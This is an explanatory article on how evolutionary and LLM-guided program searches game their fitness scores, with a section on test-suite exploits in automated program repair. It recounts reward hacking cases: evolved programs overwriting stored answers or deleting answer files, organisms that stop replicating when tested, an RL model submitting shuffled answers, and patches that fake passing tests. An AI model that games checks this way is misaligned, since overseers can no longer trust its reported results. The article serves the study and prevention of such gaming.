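# Gaming of measured fitness in evolutionary and automated search

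## How selection on a measured score works and how the score can mislead

Evolutionary search is a family of optimisation methods in which a computer generates many variants of a design, scores each one, discards most of the poor scorers and makes new variants from the rest. Engineers have applied it to antennas, robot gaits and factory schedules, and more recently to computer programs written by language models. The method needs only a score for each variant, not a theory of why a design works. It keeps whatever scores best, including variants that score well because of a flaw in the measurement or a lucky run.

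A *candidate* is one program, design or procedure that the search proposes. The *evaluator* is the code, simulator, test suite or judge model that produces the candidate's *fitness*, or measured score. The candidate's *true value* is how well it does what the designer wanted, which nobody observes directly. An *exploit* is a candidate that gains score through a flaw in the evaluator, or the trick it uses to do so. *Gaming*, or reward hacking, means producing or selecting exploits.

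### The loop

One standard test problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search starts from an initial population, perhaps a few random arrangements. The evaluator checks each arrangement for overlaps and adds up the radii to get its score. Parent selection then picks the candidates that will have offspring, favouring high scores without always taking the top one. Variation produces the offspring, either by mutation, which makes a small change to one parent, such as moving one circle slightly, or by crossover, which combines pieces of two or more parents. The evaluator scores the offspring, and a replacement rule determines which old and new candidates go into the next round. Many searches also use elitism, which carries the best-scoring candidates into the next round unchanged, so the best score never falls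 from one round to the next. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

Designers can set how strongly parent selection favours the leaders, and this setting matters a good deal once a score is inflated. Roulette-wheel selection draws each candidate with a probability proportional to its fitness, so a candidate with an absurdly high score would be drawn nearly every time. Rank-based selection uses only the order of the scores, so the same candidate would be drawn no more often than any other top-ranked candidate would be. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system for evolving programs. In one of its rank-based rules, the chance of drawing the candidate ranked r is proportional to r^(−α). With ten candidates, the leader gets about 34% of the draws when α = 1 and about 65% when α = 2.

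### When the candidates are programs

In genetic programming, the candidates are programs. The classical version represents a program as a tree of operations, mutates it by replacing a branch with a random one, and crosses two programs by swapping branches. Most of these changes make the program worse, so the search needs many evaluations. Programs also offer more ways to game the score than designs do, because a program can do anything its execution environment permits, while a list of circle positions can exploit little more than a loose overlap check.

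LLM-driven search uses a large language model to edit programs. The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts open to change, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. In each cycle, the controller draws a parent and some "inspiration" programs from a database and builds a prompt from their code and scores. The language model returns a diff, which lists passages to replace and their replacements. The controller applies the diff, the evaluator runs the child program, and the database stores the child with its results. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports the same pipeline in OpenEvolve, an unofficial open-source reimplementation,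 and puts a typical run at hundreds to thousands of cycles.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The paper contrasts a language model's edits with random character flips, because the model's edits take account of the syntax, the logic of the parent program and any advice in the prompt. Most of the evolved programs search for a mathematical object instead of writing one down. Each search program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

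The database serves as the population, and two methods keep it from filling up with near-copies of one early success. In the island model, several subpopulations evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. MAP-Elites groups programs into a grid of cells by their features and keeps the best scorer in each cell, so elitism applies within each cell. OpenEvolve includes code length and structural diversity as built-in features, and a sample configuration sorts code length into ten levels. A short program then has to beat only other short programs to survive. AlphaEvolve's database takes ideas from both the island model and MAP-Elites. Some set-ups also filter programs before they enter the database. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the database.

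According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the commercial service provides the language models, the program database and the prompt sampler, and the customer designs the evaluator. So the evaluator, on which everything else depends, is usually new code written for one problem and untested in any earlier search.

### Three parts of a score

A simple decomposition separates the ways in which a score can mislead:

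measured score = true value + gain from exploits + noise

When the evaluator scores the same candidate many times, the scatter around the average is noise. Any gap between the average and the true value is the middle term of the sum. This term is near zero when the evaluator is sound and the candidate doesn't exploit it, and it can be negative when the evaluator scores good work too low. The sum assumes that true value and score share the same units, a simplification that makes the argument easier to follow.

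The search selects on the sum of true value, exploits and noise, so it raises all three. How much it raises each part depends on how much that part varies among the candidates. If the parts are independent and roughly normal, and a candidate scores d points above average, each part contributes on average d times its share of the total variance. For example, if the variances were 4 for true value, 1 for exploits and 5 for noise, a candidate 10 points above average would on average get 4 of those points from true value, 1 from exploits and 5 from noise.

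If the evaluator instead scores every candidate five times and uses the mean, the variance of the noise drops from 5 to 1. Of a 10-point lead, about 6.7 points are now real and 1.7 are luck. Exploits account for the other 1.7, up from 1, because averaging reduces the noise but leaves the exploits unchanged. If the flaw is closed but each candidate is still scored only once, luck's share rises instead, to about 5.6 points, and the other 4.4 are real. Someone who runs such a search has to both reduce noise and close flaws, and success at one is no evidence about the other.

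Modeling exploit gains with a normal curve understates how much they can distort selection. Unlike measurement error, which is spread across all candidates, exploit gains are zero for most candidates and enormous for a few. A rare large gain can therefore outweigh everything else at the top of the ranking, where candidates are selected. In the circle-packing runs that Ishibashi and colleagues made without a check for exploits, the best recorded score exceeded ten billion. The score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles inside a unit square, and no valid arrangement can reach 13 because each radius is at most one half.

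Repeating an evaluation does not help when the evaluator accepts invalid output. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to evolve rules for compressing the memory that a language model keeps of a long prompt. A rule is supposed to pick a limited number of tokens to keep. One mutation removed the code that cut the list to length, so the rule returned every token, and the score rose sharply because nothing had been discarded. A hundred repetitions would have confirmed that score. The researchers changed the evaluator so that it treats a rule that keeps the full memory as invalid.

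That repair does not address luck. In their main run the two scoring stages used 2% and 5% of the benchmark, and on so small a sample a rule may score well because the questions happen to suit it. Averaging repeated evaluations can reduce this luck if the evaluator draws fresh questions each time. If it reuses the same questions and random seed, it returns an identical score each time, and averaging cannot separate luck from merit. OpenEvolve seeds every component by default, including evaluation, which helps with reproducing runs but means that a steady score does not show that the score is free of noise. Like an exploit, luck that is fixed by the questions and seed persists when the evaluation is repeated, and the search can build on it.

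Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, found overfitting in programming-contest problems, where the search is scored on public tests and the organisers hold back private ones. From 30 runs, they took each program that had set a new best public score and rescored it on the private tests. On one problem, the ShinkaEvolve run improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while the OpenEvolve run gained 1,606. The public scores alone would not have revealed this difference. Two of the four systems they compared overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on.

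### How one inflated score spreads

Noise and exploits also differ in whether children inherit the advantage. A lucky candidate doesn't pass on its luck, because each child gets its own evaluation, although elitism may keep the parent's lucky score for the rest of the run. An exploit is part of the code, so the child inherits it, scores high for the same reason, and becomes a parent in turn.

Ishibashi and colleagues used settings that follow OpenEvolve's official ones, and these show roughly how fast an exploit can spread. The population is split into five islands of at most five programs each, and 70% of parents come from the top 20% by score. If that draw stays within an island, the top 20% is a single program, so one program with an inflated score would supply about 70% of the parents there. After every 50 completed programs, each island copies its best to its neighbours in a ring. An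 exploit that keeps the top score can reach all five islands within four exchanges, even if copying goes in only one direction, and the runs lasted for hundreds of programs.

In search with a language model, an exploit can also spread through the prompt, which contains programs other than the parent. OpenEvolve's sample configuration includes the three top scorers. The prompt may therefore include an exploit, labelled with its high score, and the model can copy it into a lineage that never contained it. MAP-Elites slows the takeover because an exploit displaces only the program in its own cell, but it also helps the exploit persist, because only a higher-scoring program in that cell can replace it.

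Later edits might delete the trick, but a winning program usually goes through few of them. Pelleriti and colleagues traced winning programs back to their starting points in runs of 100 iterations and found a median of six generations in the mathematical tasks and four in the programming contests. Deleted code can also return. About 30% of the lines that the searches added were exact copies of lines they had removed earlier, though that figure covers all kinds of code and doesn't show how often exploits return.

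Ishibashi and colleagues found a good valid solution even in runs dominated by an exploit, although they argue that such an exploit makes the rest of a search "effectively meaningless". The runs with the ten-billion scores had no filter to keep exploits out of the parent pool, but they still produced a valid packing of 2.63599, equal to the best from the runs with a filter. Three parents in ten came from outside the top 20%, which may have allowed lineages without the exploit to survive. With two runs per condition on one problem, these results show only that an exploit need not ruin a search, and picking the highest score at the end would still select the exploit.

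### Older laws, reinforcement learning and intention

Social scientists described the general problem long ago. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more prone the indicator becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Both men had in mind people who notice the measure and adapt to it, but an evolutionary search produces the same result without anyone noticing the measure.

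The closest parallel within AI is reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model's weights to make whatever earned reward more likely. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes training a model for machine-learning engineering, reports that on difficult tasks some models randomly shuffled the sample answer file and submitted it, and the reward levelled off very low. The remedy was a second model that inspected the code before it ran and gave flagged attempts a reward of −0.5.

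Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search both optimise the measured score, so they create the same pressure to exploit it, but they store exploits differently. Reinforcement learning writes an exploit into the model's weights as a habit, which may carry over to other tasks and which nobody can simply delete. Evolutionary search usually leaves the language model's weights unchanged and stores the exploit as a program, which a person can read and delete from the database along with its descendants. Rare exploits are a bigger problem in evolutionary search, however, because an archive needs to receive an exploit only once to keep it, whereas a reinforcement-learning update typically averages over a batch of attempts.

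None of this requires an intent to cheat. In Poudel and colleagues' work, the edit that broke the token limit removed one slice of a list, and a random deletion could have done the same. Selection acts on an edit's score, regardless of how the edit came about. Intention, or something resembling it, can affect only how often exploits arise. The choice of language model seems to affect this frequency. Ishibashi and colleagues flagged between about 8% and 17% of candidates as exploits when the stronger of two models wrote the code, and none when the weaker one did. The form of the edit matters too. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which covers AI-driven research on computer systems, reports more frequent and subtler reward hacking when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could submit only diffs.

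## Writing the score: goals that earlier searches met in the wrong way

Every exploit depends on a gap between what the designer wanted and what the evaluator measures. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for first-hand stories of surprising results, and published 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 more from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. Contributors sent in what had surprised them and nobody counted the uneventful runs, so neither collection shows how often exploits occur. The collections are useful mainly for showing what kinds of gap occur, and each kind suggests something to check before a search starts.

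### Cheaper ways to raise the number

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with a small neural network controlling their joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The early winners were tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to keep moving. If its base stays in place, a ten-metre tower moves its centre about five metres sideways as it topples, which averages half a metre per second over the trial. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims had to give each creature time to fall before he started measuring its movement.

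Peter Krcah met a similar problem when breeding creatures to jump, and his first fix failed. He initially scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some very tall creatures now improved their scores nearly tenfold. Krcah understood why only when he watched them move. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

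Jumping raises both of Krcah's numbers, but so does being tall. Tallness is easier for a search to find, because almost any tall body falls over, while a gait needs limbs and timing that fit together. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici saw the same bias in a harmless form. They evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on a small robot, and many robots reached the light by spinning instead of steering. A very large share of the possible settings produced spinning, and only a tiny share produced the delicate balance that steering needs. A designer looking for easy ways to raise a score can therefore start with what a random candidate is likely to do.

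### Errors in the simulator

Some of Sims's swimming creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts very fast, which gave them free energy through a numerical error in his simulator. The simulator used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. The resulting error is small for slow motion and grows quickly for fast motion. For a mass on a spring, the simplest version of the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where ω is the rate of oscillation and Δt is the length of the step. The energy takes about 7,000 steps to double when ωΔt = 0.01 and about 70 when ωΔt = 0.1.

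In later work on soft robots by Nick Cheney and colleagues, candidates could influence the length of the simulator's time step. To save computation, the simulator took longer steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution shrank the bodies to a few cells, and the lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at ground contact and changed how the step was calculated. Any setting that trades accuracy for speed is worth checking if candidates can affect it.

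Programs can also score well because of an arithmetic error in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. He wanted a quick but gentle stop, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The programs were applying a force too large for the computer to store, and the number rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator therefore calculated zero stress and gave a perfect score.

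A designer can catch errors like these without foreseeing the particular trick by checking results against facts that must hold. An aircraft that lands at speed v and stops within a distance d has an average deceleration of v²/2d. At 70 metres per second and 100 metres, this is about 25 metres per second squared, so an evaluator can reject any run in which the aircraft is recorded as stopping fully with a lower peak deceleration. Likewise, a swimming creature cannot gain more energy than its joints supply.

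### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Sometimes the score measures the right thing, but the specification omits requirements that every expert takes for granted. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that outperformed by a factor of two two families of designs previously thought likely to be optimal. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's group tried to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each layout with a standard criterion from geology. The high-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks, which an expert immediately rejected.

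William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested energy model as the score. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, but the next run found arrangements that had excellent energies and broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably worked well for the arrangements they normally gave it, but a search also tries arrangements that no physicist would consider.

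A missing constraint can cause physical damage when the candidate controls a real machine. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of a neural network that learned to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. It held the plasma stable for two seconds, which astonished the physicists, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the controller's options and retrained it. The new controller worked without the strain. A hard limit of this kind is often safer than a penalty in the score, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty.

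Experts rarely volunteer such limits, since they seem too obvious. It helps to push every quantity the candidate can set to an extreme and show the expert the result. An expert shown a drawing of a 20-metre lens will name the missing constraint sooner than one asked for a complete specification.

### Candidates that fit the test and nothing else

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn, within one lifetime, which objects were food and which were poison. They shuffled the objects' roles every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by reversing its response to the last reward. Randomising the order solved the problem. Testing a candidate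 that ignores its input altogether would have exposed this flaw in one run.

Measuring for too short a time can create the same kind of flaw. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on real hardware without the capacitors that normally set the frequency. Their score rewarded a strong output that stayed close to 25 kHz for two milliseconds, or only 50 cycles. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. It was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and some of those signals held steady for two milliseconds. Sampling for longer, or in another room, would have distinguished it from an oscillator.

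Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating when they were tested. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete to survive, with no explicit score. Those that performed certain tasks ran faster and therefore replicated faster. Ofria wanted to remove that advantage so that he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately. His system paused at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat at first and then started to rise. Ofria found that the isolated environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. They avoided deletion and replicated quickly everywhere else.

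Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms now performed the speed-giving tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed such a task with probability p survived a single test with probability 1 − p, and if it survived, its lineage benefited from the extra speed. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the population itself and deleting any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestor. This worked because there was no longer a separate test in which organisms could behave differently.

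### Credit for results the candidate did not produce

A score that records only the outcome is the same however that outcome was reached. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry used an evolved neural network whose output could name squares at enormous distances. It won many games by opening with a very distant move. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. Logging forfeits separately from wins on the board would show at once how these games were won.

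In the first StarCraft II experiments that Jakob Foerster described to Dharna and colleagues, researchers trained agents to command armies. The agents won, and their rewards rose, because they had learned to run out of the area in which they had control. The game's fairly competent built-in player then took over and fought the battle for them. The team changed the boundary rules so that the built-in player no longer stepped in.

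The oldest case of misplaced credit comes from Eurisko, a program that invented concepts and heuristics (rules of thumb) in fields from number theory to war games. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program gave each concept a Worth between 0 and 1,000 and revised it with experience. In a war game about designing space fleets, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made them useless. Eurisko's fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982, so the ratings were clearly of some use. Eurisko also recorded who had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, every entry at first named Lenat, and a growing number later named the heuristic responsible.

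One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, labelled H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see what made it so good. Close monitoring showed that H59 got its high Worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth. This was difficult to prevent because heuristics could modify all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the code at a protected level, where the heuristics could not change it.

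Forty years later, programs evolved by FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, exploited a similar weakness. The evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer. Alex Novikov, who worked on the system, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch located the stored answer in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. In any search over programs, it is worth listing everything the evaluator reads to compute a score and testing whether a candidate can write to any of it.

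### What persists with language models

The exploits that Dharna and colleagues describe date from 2002 to 2024, so they are not direct evidence about the models of 2025 and 2026. But they show that the older kinds of gap recur in searches that language models write or guide. Novikov's other examples from FunSearch include programs that returned complex numbers where the evaluator was meant to receive ordinary decimals, and others that returned vectors whose entries were all the same. The second trick closely resembles the carbon atoms stacked on one point, because in both cases the search reached a degenerate case that the scoring formula did not handle. Two of the collection's cases also involve candidates that fooled the models judging them.

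An evaluator may also work with one search and fail with a stronger one. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, with a reward based on a language model's judgments of progress. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent was scored as succeeding in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but it had never left the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which caused hallucinations that made every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the evaluator checked only the appearance. Earlier algorithms had attempted the same task without finding this exploit. The researchers suspect that their agent found it by exploring more deeply, though they did not isolate the cause.

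A search can exploit a flawed score without using a language model. A University of Freiburg team applied a simple evolutionary method to the Atari game Q\*bert, and Lehman and colleagues report that it found a sequence of moves after which the game stayed on the first level and awarded points indefinitely. The record rose from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers had not known of the bug, although they had worked on a different version. In decades of play, people had evidently not tested the scoring the way the search did.

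Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models "supercharge" such failures, but one of their own cases is partly evidence against this. OpenAI trained an agent for the game Minecraft on videos of human play and then rewarded it for obtaining items. The agent learned to click on a recipe and quickly close the inventory, which made an unusable phantom item appear and earned the full reward. A version pretrained only on the first minutes of human games did not do this, which the researchers attribute to its stronger tendency to craft items properly. Pretraining can therefore lead a model towards an exploit or away from one. Researchers selected these anecdotes because they were surprising, so we can't tell from them which happens more often.

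### Trying trivial candidates before launch

Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to adopt an "adversarial mindset" and look for ways in which harmless-looking design decisions could be exploited. Designers can make this routine by writing exploits by hand before running the search. They list trivial ways to score well, write each as a candidate, run it through the real evaluator, and compare its score with that of a modest candidate that does the task as intended. If a trivial candidate scores higher, the score needs another constraint. Designers rerun the whole list after every change, because a repair can create a new loophole, as Krcah's did.

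The cases above supply most of the list:

- a candidate that does nothing, or ignores its input
- an empty output, which once satisfied the tests for a sorting program, or an output of the wrong type
- an output whose parts are all identical
- the largest and smallest permitted value of every quantity the candidate can set
- a candidate that makes an opponent or another component crash
- a candidate that only tries to change the evaluator's records

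Krcah's jumping task shows how the procedure works. Suppose every body stands at rest when the trial begins. The genuine jumper is 15 cm tall and jumps 7 cm. One trivial candidate is a motionless column 100 cm tall. The other is a light pole of the same height with a heavy 20 cm block at the top, which kicks itself over fast enough to land on the block. The table gives rough heights in centimetres under four scores. The first two are Krcah's, and the others are further attempted repairs.

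| Candidate | Peak height of centre of gravity | Peak height of the block that started lowest | Largest gap under the whole body | Rise of centre of gravity after leaving the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest jumper | 14.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Motionless column | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toppling pole | 90 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

The column beats the honest jumper under the first score but not under the second, while the pole beats the jumper under all four. Measuring the gap under the whole body does not exclude the pole, because a fast enough kick lifts its foot off the ground as it topples. After about 0.2 seconds the pole is level and has fallen only 20 cm, so the whole pole is briefly about 60 cm above the ground.

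The fourth score fails because the pole can bounce, which is easy to miss on paper. During the fall, the centre of gravity only goes down, from 90 cm to 10 cm, which should earn nothing. But if the simulator lets the head bounce at half its landing speed, the pole rises again by 20 cm, a quarter of the distance it fell and nearly three times the height of the genuine jump. Whether this happens depends on how the simulator handles contact, so the candidate has to be tested in the actual evaluator.

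A fifth version counts only how far the airborne centre of gravity rises above both its take-off height and its resting height. The pole now scores zero, because its bounce peaks at 30 cm and its resting height was 90 cm. The body that really jumps still scores 7 cm. A pole that lies flat, stands up and hops 1 cm scores 1 cm. The next body to test is one that knocks two of its own corners together, because a bug in how Sims's simulator handled such collisions threw creatures into the air. If that body flies, no definition of height will help, and the evaluator needs the energy check.

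A score that passes the whole list may still be open to other tricks. Lehman and colleagues warn that exploits seem more predictable in hindsight than they were, and few people would have listed a somersaulting pole before seeing one. A short trial run, with someone watching the best candidates, can add tricks that the designer did not think of. The list is also useful whenever someone simplifies the evaluator. A standard benchmark for walking robots ends the trial when the torso drops too low, mainly to save computation and stabilize training. When Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed that rule to see which gaits would appear, their simulated humanoid fell over at once and slid along on its hips.

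Constraints can also exclude good solutions that merely look wrong. Babak Hodjat's system evolved a set of rules for routing a signal that seemed too small to do the job. The experimenters suspected an exploit and tested the set on every possible case, and it was correct every time. It relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules. Requiring a minimum number of rules would have excluded this solution, while the exhaustive test accepted it and would still have caught an exploit.

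## Test cases as fitness in genetic programming and program repair

Genetic programming usually measures fitness with a set of test cases, each pairing an input xᵢ with the output yᵢ that a correct program should produce. The fitness of a program p is the number of cases for which p(xᵢ) = yᵢ. This score is easy to compute, and most software projects already have a test suite. But the score does not depend on what the program does with inputs outside the test cases, so a program could store the expected outputs, return anything for other inputs, and score as high as a correct program.

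Most wrong programs that pass their tests are less blatant. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes a student's function for finding the median of three numbers. It failed when the first number was the largest and the second the smallest, and it passed five of six tests. An automated repair tool found an edit that passed all six. The edited function returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. That is correct for the only such test, (2, 0, 1), but the function now returns 8 for (6, 2, 8) and 2 for (8, 6, 2), when the median of both is 6. Of the six possible orders of three different numbers, the student's version failed for one and the repaired version fails for two, even though it passes more of the tests.

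### GenProg

Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced the repair tool GenProg in 2009. It takes a faulty C program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. The passing tests check behaviour that the repair should preserve.

GenProg first finds the statements that run during the failing tests, since the fault probably lies there. It then generates random patches that delete statements or copy in statements from elsewhere in the program. It never writes new code, on the assumption that a program that does something wrong in one place often does it correctly in another. To score a patch, GenProg applies it, runs the tests and adds up the weights of the tests that pass. It selects parents at random, favoring higher scores, then recombines and mutates them. The search stops when a candidate passes every test or the budget runs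 out. If a patch succeeds, GenProg removes its unnecessary edits. In the main evaluation, according to Langdon's online bibliography of genetic programming, each run had a population of 40 and at most ten generations.

Two of the anecdotes in Lehman and colleagues' collection come from GenProg. In one, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked that the output was in order but not that it contained the same items as the input. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In the other, the tests compared a program's output with a stored file of correct answers. One candidate deleted the file, and the comparison treated the missing file as a perfect match, for that candidate and for others evaluated after it. A better definition of the task would have prevented the first exploit but not the second, because the file also had to be stored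 where candidates could not delete it.

### The dispute over 55 repairs

In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) report fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each. The bugs came from eight open-source programs, including the PHP and Python interpreters, with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. SIGEVO, a society for evolutionary computation, gives the cost of all 105 runs as $403, or $7.32 per successful repair, in its prize notice *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

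Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT checked the 414 patches that GenProg had produced for the 55 defects (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, 2015). They call a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and *correct* if it eliminates the defect. They applied each patch, recompiled the program and compared its outputs with the right ones. Only 110 patches were plausible, covering 18 defects, and five were correct, covering two defects.

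So 304 patches had passed tests whose inputs they handled incorrectly, because the code that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts didn't check the output, only that the program finished with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success. 137 of the 155 libtiff patches got through this way. The script that ran the PHP tests was itself written in PHP, and the harness executed it with the patched interpreter. A patch could therefore pass by making the script exit with code 0 after a failed test. It could also pass by crashing the script, because the harness discarded the part of the status code that records a crash. Slides from Qi and colleagues' talk (2015) show an accepted patch that amounted to a main program that only calls exit with code 0.

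Qi and colleagues also examined RSRepair, which replaces the genetic search with random search, and AE, a deterministic relative. They then built a fourth system, Kali, that can only remove functionality. Kali deletes a statement or block, makes a condition always true or always false, or inserts an early return. It considered fewer than 1,700 patches for each defect it patched, while the earlier systems considered tens of thousands.

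| System | Defects reported as repaired | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | (new system) | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the other systems because they too were mostly deleting things. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to one deletion or one inserted return or exit, however complicated the edit looked. Typically, only the failing test exercised a feature, so removing the feature eliminated the failure without making any other test fail. One patch to gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files. Deletion is the right fix for a few defects, and for two of Kali's three correct patches, the human developers had also just deleted an if statement.

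Some deletions were dangerous. In slides from a talk, Weimer (2013) had explained why programs survive small random edits with the line "Only attackers and bugs care about unspecified, untested behavior." One libtiff defect was a badly written check for integer overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back a known vulnerability that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code. The test suite contained a case in which the check fired wrongly but none in which it was needed.

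The corrected counts also raise the cost per repair. If the 105 runs cost $403 and yielded two correct repairs, each correct repair cost about $200, excluding the cost of paying a developer to find the two among the 18 plausible ones.

Stronger tests removed the exploits but did not lead GenProg to correct repairs. Qi and colleagues repaired the harness, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg with the same random seeds. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong, and none after they added two more tests. Part of the reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. A later system, SPR, had correct patches for 20 of the defects in its search space, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's.

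The sample has limits. The MIT group counted 36 of the 105 "defects" as deliberate changes of functionality, not bugs. The results also all depend on one set of test suites, and deletion should succeed less often where tests cover the faulty feature more thoroughly. But a separate study of 224 Java bugs, *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), found a similar pattern. Qi and colleagues report that it judged only 8 of 42 plausible patches to be undoubtedly correct.

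### A second test suite

The MIT group judged correctness by inspection, whereas Smith and colleagues, including Le Goues, measured it with tests that the search had never used. They took 998 buggy student submissions for six small programming assignments in an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other to cover every branch of a reference solution.

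The researchers gave the repair tools the instructor's suite, or a random part of it, and held back the KLEE suite. Over 62,240 attempts per tool, GenProg found a patch for about 60% of the buggy versions. Each patch necessarily passed all the tests GenProg had been given, but the median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, which Smith and colleagues call by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

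Patches generalized better when the tools received more of the instructor's test suite. They also generalized much better when the search used the instructor's tests and the researchers checked the results with KLEE's tests than when the two suites were swapped. The failed median repair came from a search on KLEE's tests, which contain many repeated numbers. Full branch coverage of a reference solution therefore does not guarantee that a suite can guide a search, because a wrong program has its own branches.

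Smith and colleagues also compared the tools with the students, and the results partly defend the tools. The students had also worked against the instructor's suite, seeing only how many tests they passed, and many of their final programs failed held-out tests too. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The students were novices writing programs of about 20 lines, so the result is weak evidence about professional developers. Qi and colleagues make the related point that a thin test suite can be adequate for professionals who know what the software is for but inadequate for a search guided only by the suite.

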